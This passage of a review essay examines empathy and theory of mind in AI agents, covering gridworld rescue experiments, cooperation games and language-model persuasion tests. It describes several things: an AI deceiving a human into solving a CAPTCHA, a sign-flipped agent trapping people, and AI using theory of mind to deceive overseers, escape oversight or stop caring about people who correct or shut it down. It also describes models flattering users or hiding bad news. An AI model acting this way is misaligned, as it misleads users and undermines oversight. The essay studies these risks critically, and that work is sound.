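| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped: vats left whole | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
| Rescue requires a detour: rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Rescue requires a detour: vats left whole | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |

An agent with only the task reward saved the trapped person 98.7% of the time when the vat stood on its route, but only as a side effect of taking a shortcut. When the vat stood off to the side, it never saved the person. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate there to 99.8%, which is strong evidence that the term caused the rescues. Like the agent with only the task reward, Empathic DQN did well when the trapped person was close to the shortest path and poorly when a rescue required a detour.

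The side-effect penalty mattered most when nobody was trapped. Without it, the agent broke nearly every vat in the simplest layout, and with it 99.2% of them survived. The penalty was less effective in the C-shaped layout, where a third of the vats broke even though nobody was trapped. The researchers show a run in that layout in which the agent takes the long way round, but it evidently didn't do so reliably.

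In the detour layout, the agent walked further to strike the occupied vat from above, because striking from the left would also have broken an empty one. The side-effect penalty may not explain this detour, since agents without it left slightly more vats whole (0.561 against 0.519). Tong and colleagues suggest that sparing vats may also be in other people's interests. This is plausible under their formula, because breaking a vat also removes possible futures for the trapped person, and the empathy term includes that loss.

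The results hardly changed in most layouts when the researchers varied the weights between 1 and 20, though with both weights at 1 the agent sometimes went back to smashing vats as a shortcut. The researchers trained an agent in each layout, so the success rates show that one formula works in six settings. The group also claims that the motive would hold up in new situations, but these results don't test whether an agent trained in one layout would behave well in another.

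### How intrinsic is the motive?

Both papers call the agent's motivation intrinsic, and Tong and colleagues describe the result as autonomous alignment. These terms are partly justified, since nobody tells the agent which square to visit or which vat to break.

In both models, the agents work out how to help, but their designers chose to reward helping. $R_{total}$ is an explicitly specified reward function for these behaviours, although Tong and colleagues say that their agent manages without one. Its designers decided that another's gains should count in the agent's favour, and with a negative $\beta$ the same agent would have a reason to leave people in vats. Feifei Zhao and colleagues likewise say that they amplified the weight of the altruistic reward so that helping would come first.

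An experiment from outside the group gives similar evidence. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes simple agents that must keep their internal state in balance and can share food. They shared reliably only when the experimenters linked their internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other. Perceiving a partner's need was not enough by itself, but adding perception to the link made sharing more selective.

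I don't think being designed makes a motive fake. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that human sympathy also works through a reward function, which evolution built into the brain. If Byrnes is right, people didn't choose their basic concern for others either. Whether the designers rewarded the right thing matters more for safety.

### Relief, options and welfare

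Feifei Zhao and colleagues reward the agent when a visible sign of distress disappears. In the main experiment, red on the board always means danger and only a rescue turns the companion green, so the sign matches the companion's welfare. In other settings the two can differ. The agent would not help someone who suffers without showing it, and it might give the wrong kind of help to someone who cries during a necessary injection.

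Byrnes points out that human sympathy responds to how others seem to be doing, and that it can motivate people to look away from suffering as well as to relieve it. The dopamine model appears to have the same problem. If the agent could stop seeing red by turning away, its distress neurons would stop firing and it would get the same relief as it would from helping. The main experiment did not give the agent that option.

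The dopamine formula also measures changes in distress rather than its amount. If a companion stays red, the expected dopamine level falls towards the actual one, and after ten steps only about 11% of the original penalty remains. Taken literally, this means that the agent gets used to another's suffering. Feifei Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on outward expressions, that empathy can produce bias and vulnerability to manipulation, and that they did not study the conflicts between norms involved in real moral decisions.

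Tong and colleagues measure something closer to the options open to another agent. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) had used a related idea, training an agent to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach. Both methods are attractive because the helper doesn't need to know what the other agent wants. For example, opening a door can help the other agent pursue many different goals.

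However, the options a person has are also an imperfect measure of their welfare. The random rewards in Tong's model are never negative, so no imagined outcome can be worse than getting no reward. Unlocking a medicine cupboard for a toddler would count as help, because it gives the toddler more things to do. Pain would hardly count if it left a person free to move.

The model also judges the other person's options by what the agent has experienced. Tong and colleagues therefore made vats trap the agent too, to give it a basis for empathy. An agent that could climb out of any vat might see little reason to free a child who couldn't. The random goals account for differences in what people want but not in what they can do, so part of the 2020 robot's limitation remains.

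Helping one person can harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that increase a user's empowerment, roughly the user's ability to influence what happens next. This assistance reduced a bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of their randomly generated gridworlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Tong's empathy term has no rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so a designer would have to add one.

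Tong and colleagues concede that their environment is too simple to capture human altruism and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding morality. They hope large language models might eventually provide some of that understanding.

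## 2025–2026: Can an agent that understands minds also manipulate them?

The helping agents of 2024 and 2025 use what they infer about others to help, because their designers rewarded helping. A con artist selling a worthless investment benefits from much the same inferences, such as what the buyer believes, what the buyer fears and which facts the buyer hasn't seen. If theory of mind is a general ability, giving it to an AI makes the AI better at whatever it is already trying to do, including causing harm.

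*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes the benefits and risks of theory of mind in language models. A model that infers users' intentions can tell whether someone asking for help with a tax return wants an adviser or wants to fill in the form, and it can explain things at the right level. But a model that tracks what users know can also deceive them more easily. Street cites a case in which GPT-4 convinced a person that it was a human with a visual impairment, so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Such behaviour could arise by accident, or companies and political campaigns could exploit it deliberately. Users would struggle to notice, since a model can mislead them just by leaving something out.

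In *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, Hewson (2024) wants to build theory of mind into AI but warns that if a model learns to look kind while pursuing other goals, its ability to infer thoughts "could end up working against us". Hewson therefore proposes pairing theory of mind with an objective of maximising the rewards of everyone the model knows.

### Changing one sign

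In Tong's model of the boy and the vat, an agent that helps differs little from one that harms. In the previous section's invented example, the empathy weight $\beta$ and the side-effect weight $\alpha$ were both 10. Smashing the vat improved the child's prospects by 0.7, and the agent smashed it.

Now set $\beta$ to −5 and leave everything else alone. Smashing the vat scores

$$\frac{-0.01-10(0.2)-5(0.7)}{(10-5)/2}\approx-2.20$$

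and waiting scores −0.004, so the agent leaves the child inside. An indifferent agent, with $\beta=0$, would do the same here to spare the vat. The difference shows if the agent can also push a child into a vat, lowering the child's prospects by 0.7 without breaking anything. That would score about +1.40, while reaching the agent's own goal would earn only about 0.40. The agent would go out of its way to trap people, using exactly the estimates that previously told it whom to rescue.

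This is a deduction from the formula, and Tong and colleagues tested only positive weights. It also works only while $\beta$ is smaller in magnitude than $\alpha$. If the two cancel out, the divisor is zero. If $\beta$ is more negative still, the divisor becomes negative and reverses the sign of every term, including the task reward. Making the agent more hostile would therefore require changing the divisor too, which would be easy because the code is public.

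A hostile designer can reverse any goal, so the example doesn't seem to be a special problem for empathy. But it does count against treating theory of mind as a safety feature in itself, because both versions of the agent are equally good at perspective-taking. The group's proposal still holds if someone can give the agent the right motive and keep it in place.

### People who understand without caring

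Research on people also suggests that someone can understand others without caring about them. In a 2004 review of the neuroscience of empathy, Jean Decety and Philip Jackson described people with psychopathy as able to infer what others think and feel, but lacking the emotional response that would make them care. Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman estimated in 2011 that people with psychopathy make up about 1% of the population and 15–25% of prisoners.

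Bullying is a less extreme case. In 1999 Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham gave schoolchildren stories that tested their understanding of characters' thoughts and feelings. Children who led the bullying scored higher than their followers and victims, contrary to the stereotype of the bully as socially clumsy.

These are correlations, and psychopathy involves more than a lack of empathy, so they don't establish that missing concern causes the harm. But they are good evidence that a person can understand others well without wanting to help them. In *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (*Science Robotics*, 2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that artificial empathy needs an affective side, because a robot with only the cognitive side could behave like a sociopath. Feifei Zhao and colleagues cite the article in support of the lab's approach.

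Steven Byrnes's account of the brain offers one explanation for the split. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it, a learning subsystem picks up knowledge over a lifetime, while a mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets goals and sends reward signals. On this account, the learning subsystem would learn about other minds, but concern for them would depend on the steering subsystem. Byrnes hopes to give AI motives modelled on human social drives, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls writing code that would produce good motives "an unsolved problem".

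### Prediction without concern

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities in simulated agents. The agents played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

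One module predicts the partner's next move. A separate number, $\lambda$, determines how much the partner's points matter to the agent, which scores each move as

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{own points}+\lambda\times\text{partner's points}$$

The effect of $\lambda$ follows from the payoffs:

| Partner's move | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Cooperating scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
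| Cooperates | 3 | $5(1-\lambda)$ | $\lambda>0.4$ |
| Defects | $5\lambda$ | 1 | $\lambda>0.2$ |

In 100-round matches, pairs of purely selfish agents ($\lambda=0$) never cooperated with each other. Mutual cooperation stayed at zero when the researchers gave both agents a module that learned about the partner from its behaviour. With the same module and $\lambda=0.6$, the agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

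This result illustrates the objection clearly, but it was almost inevitable. The agents looked only one move ahead, and a selfish agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does, so even accurate predictions could not have given it a reason to cooperate.

Prediction was more helpful in another experiment. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent that cared a little ($\lambda=0.3$) with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one move ahead, and 95% when it looked two moves ahead and could foresee the partner's response. So understanding others can make an agent more cooperative when they can return favours, but this offers little protection to people who have nothing the agent needs.

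The researchers also tried negative weights. Agents that valued only their partner's losses both defected in every round. Merely selfish agents did so in 99.9% of rounds, so in this game selfishness did almost as much damage as wanting the partner to lose.

### What language models can do with beliefs

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne test. They told language models which beliefs the characters should end up with, then let the models move characters and objects between rooms. To give Sally a false belief, a model might send her out and move the marble while she is away. Harder goals involved beliefs about beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

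Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, which combined 120 goals with five settings, including a hospital and a military base. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its performance varied more across settings than theirs did.

All the models, like the humans, were less successful at producing false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times lower for false beliefs. Slater and colleagues call this difference a positive signal for alignment. It seems weak reassurance, because humans showed the same difference and still deceive one another. The task may be harder because producing a false belief requires hiding information as well as revealing it. Models newer than GPT-5 may well have improved at it.

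The researchers told the models which beliefs to produce, so the results measure ability and provide little evidence about whether a model would deceive anyone on its own initiative. That depends more on how a model's goals or dispositions affect its behaviour.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over $10. One agent proposed a split, and the other accepted or rejected it. If they didn't agree within five rounds, both got nothing. The researchers assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless outlook. Some agents received no instructions about reasoning, while others were told to think step by step, or to consider their own beliefs and wishes, the other agent's, or both. The researchers ran 2,700 games across six models.

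The researchers report that theory-of-mind reasoning brought the agents closer to human norms, though they use "human norms" in an unusual sense. A greedy proposer matched the norm by claiming at least 70% of the money, and a selfless one by keeping at most 30%. By this definition, better alignment can mean that an agent told to be greedy follows that instruction more closely.

The reported benefit is also fragile. When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for games that were not independent of one another, the effects of the reasoning methods mostly did not hold up, though those of the assigned outlooks mostly did. Agents assigned greedy or selfless roles behaved less extremely than those roles called for. The researchers suspect that the models' earlier training on human preferences moderated their behaviour, which would be mildly good news for safety.

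These experiments fit the view that disposition matters more than skill at reading others. Varying a model's theory of mind and measuring how well it then persuaded or deceived people would test the objection more directly, but neither experiment did this.

### When others exploit the empathic agent

Concern for others creates a different risk, that somebody will exploit it. In Albarracin's game, an agent with $\lambda=0.6$ kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. The agent earned nothing while the partner earned 5 points a round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, but it valued the partner's gain, so under the scoring rule above, cooperating with a defector was worth 3 to it and defecting only 1.

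Selfish partners with the extra learning module exploited this agent no more successfully than those without it, since taking advantage of unconditional kindness requires very little insight into other minds.

Feifei Zhao and colleagues looked for the same weakness in their own model. They gave an agent with 95% empathy a companion that pretended to be in distress half the time, even when it was safe. After each rescue, the companion went on wandering and could get into trouble again. The researchers ran ten trials of up to 100 steps, then repeated the test with a check on whether the distress was real:

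| Condition | Useful rescues | Deceived rescues | Trials in which the agent reached its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive companion, no check | 124 | 63 | 4 of 10 |
| Deceptive companion, with check | 12 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Honest companion | 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Without the check, about a third of the rescues were wasted, and the agent usually failed to finish its own task. In the check, the agent noticed the companion's colour and also used theory of mind to consider what the companion could perceive nearby. It then compared this with what had caused its own distress. If nothing nearby would have distressed the agent, it treated the display as fake.

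The fall from 124 useful rescues to 12 is mostly a result of how the trials were set up. A trial ended when the agent reached its own goal, so the undefended agent spent far longer on the board with a companion that kept getting into trouble. For the same reason, the agent with the check probably encountered far fewer fakes, which makes its perfect record less impressive.

Feifei Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check worked because the deception was "unsophisticated and easy to detect". The agent in a gridworld can look for the danger, but a chatbot usually can't verify a user's claim to be in trouble. A stricter check would also make the chatbot more likely to dismiss real distress whose cause it can't see or has never experienced. Even so, the test gives the group a fair reply to its critics, which is that theory of mind can help a manipulator, but an agent that cares about others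 may need it to avoid being manipulated.

Another defence is to make kindness depend on how others behave. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed agents that give part of their reward to others as gifts. Each agent judges how friendly a partner is by comparing the value of the partner's action with the average value of the actions it might have taken instead, and gives more to friendlier partners. In the researchers' games, this promoted cooperation and limited exploitation.

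However, conditional kindness has a drawback for AI safety. An AI might classify people as unfriendly when they restrict it, correct it or switch it off. A powerful system that then stopped caring about them would be much more dangerous than one that people could occasionally trick into helping.

### Oversight and inner empathy

Zeng and colleagues accept the objection. In *Super Co-alignment*, they use theory of mind as their main example of why an AI needs both inner motives and outside control, because understanding minds could help a system escape oversight through "deception, concealment, and persuasive manipulation". They cite earlier evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in others.

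Besides setting red lines, people would oversee the system in real time and have the final say. Automated tests would help them by finding where an AI's values differ from people's, explaining the cause and correcting the difference. Zeng and colleagues think watching behaviour alone is not enough, because a system can behave well while being watched without sharing the values behind the rules.

This is more sensible than relying on empathy alone. Tools that examine a system's internal workings look particularly useful, since an agent could persuade an overseer more easily than it could distort a measurement. But the paper is a roadmap with no experiments of its own. It cites the empathy model of Feifei Zhao and colleagues and Tong's model as early demonstrations of the inner half, and neither includes a human overseer whom the agent could deceive.

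Oversight and the inner motive may also fail together. Oversight matters most when the motive has gone wrong, but a system with a bad motive and a good understanding of people has both a reason to mislead its overseers and the means to do it.

Co-alignment raises a further difficulty because Zeng and colleagues want humans and superintelligent AI to shape their values together, and expect human values to change in the process. An AI that understood people far better than they understood it would have enormous influence over that change. People might sincerely endorse their new values because the AI had given them good reasons, or because it had manipulated them. Leaving the final decision to humans doesn't show which happened, since the AI could have manipulated the people who decide. The proposal needs a way to tell the two apart, but Zeng and colleagues don't offer one.

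### From gridworlds to language models

Feifei Zhao and colleagues' model has about 16,000 parameters, while large language models have billions or more. A small model can still refute the idea that understanding always brings concern, since one agent that predicts well and doesn't care is enough. But a few agents that help on small boards can't show that the same motive would make a language model safe.

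The lab's agents understand others through their own experience, whereas language models learn about people largely from text, and an ordinary language model has no built-in distress signal that someone else's suffering could trigger. Zeng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that theory of mind and affective empathy were both relatively underdeveloped in AI. GPT-5's results in Slater's experiment suggest that this is out of date for theory of mind, and that AI now mainly lacks the motivation that affective empathy would provide.

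*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt to train language models to be less deceptive. The researchers gave each model pairs of similar prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else, and measured how much its internal activity differed between them. They then adjusted the model to shrink the difference, on the theory that a model which represents others much as it represents itself will have less basis for deceiving them. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes in total, and afterwards the models gave deceptive answers much less often in a scenario designed to test for deception.

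This approach is attractive because it needs few resources and works on the kind of system people use. It also conflicts with a central part of the lab's work. The 2020 robot passed its false-belief test by suppressing its own view when another robot's view differed. Making the representations of self and other too similar could weaken that distinction, and a model that treats its own information as shared by everyone would be a poor helper. Honesty is also only part of concern for others, since someone can be truthful without helping.

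Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a cooperative game and found units that responded both to the network's own distress and to a partner's. Wyrick argues that such shared patterns arise when a network has limited capacity and must reuse what it learns, while a network too large for its task can memorise each situation separately. If so, the empathy-like patterns found in tiny networks might not appear by themselves in much larger ones.

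The biggest difference may be in what the agents can do. In the main rescue experiment, only a rescue could end the companion's display of distress. A language model could stop a user from expressing distress by solving the user's problem, but also by flattering the user, hiding bad news or persuading the user that nothing is wrong. Street raises the related concern that models able to predict users' feelings may please them in the short term but harm their long-term interests. If developers rewarded such a model for relief, as Feifei Zhao and colleagues reward their agent, better theory of mind would make the dishonest options easier to find. The empathy reward could then lead the model to manipulate people even if it had no hostile goal.
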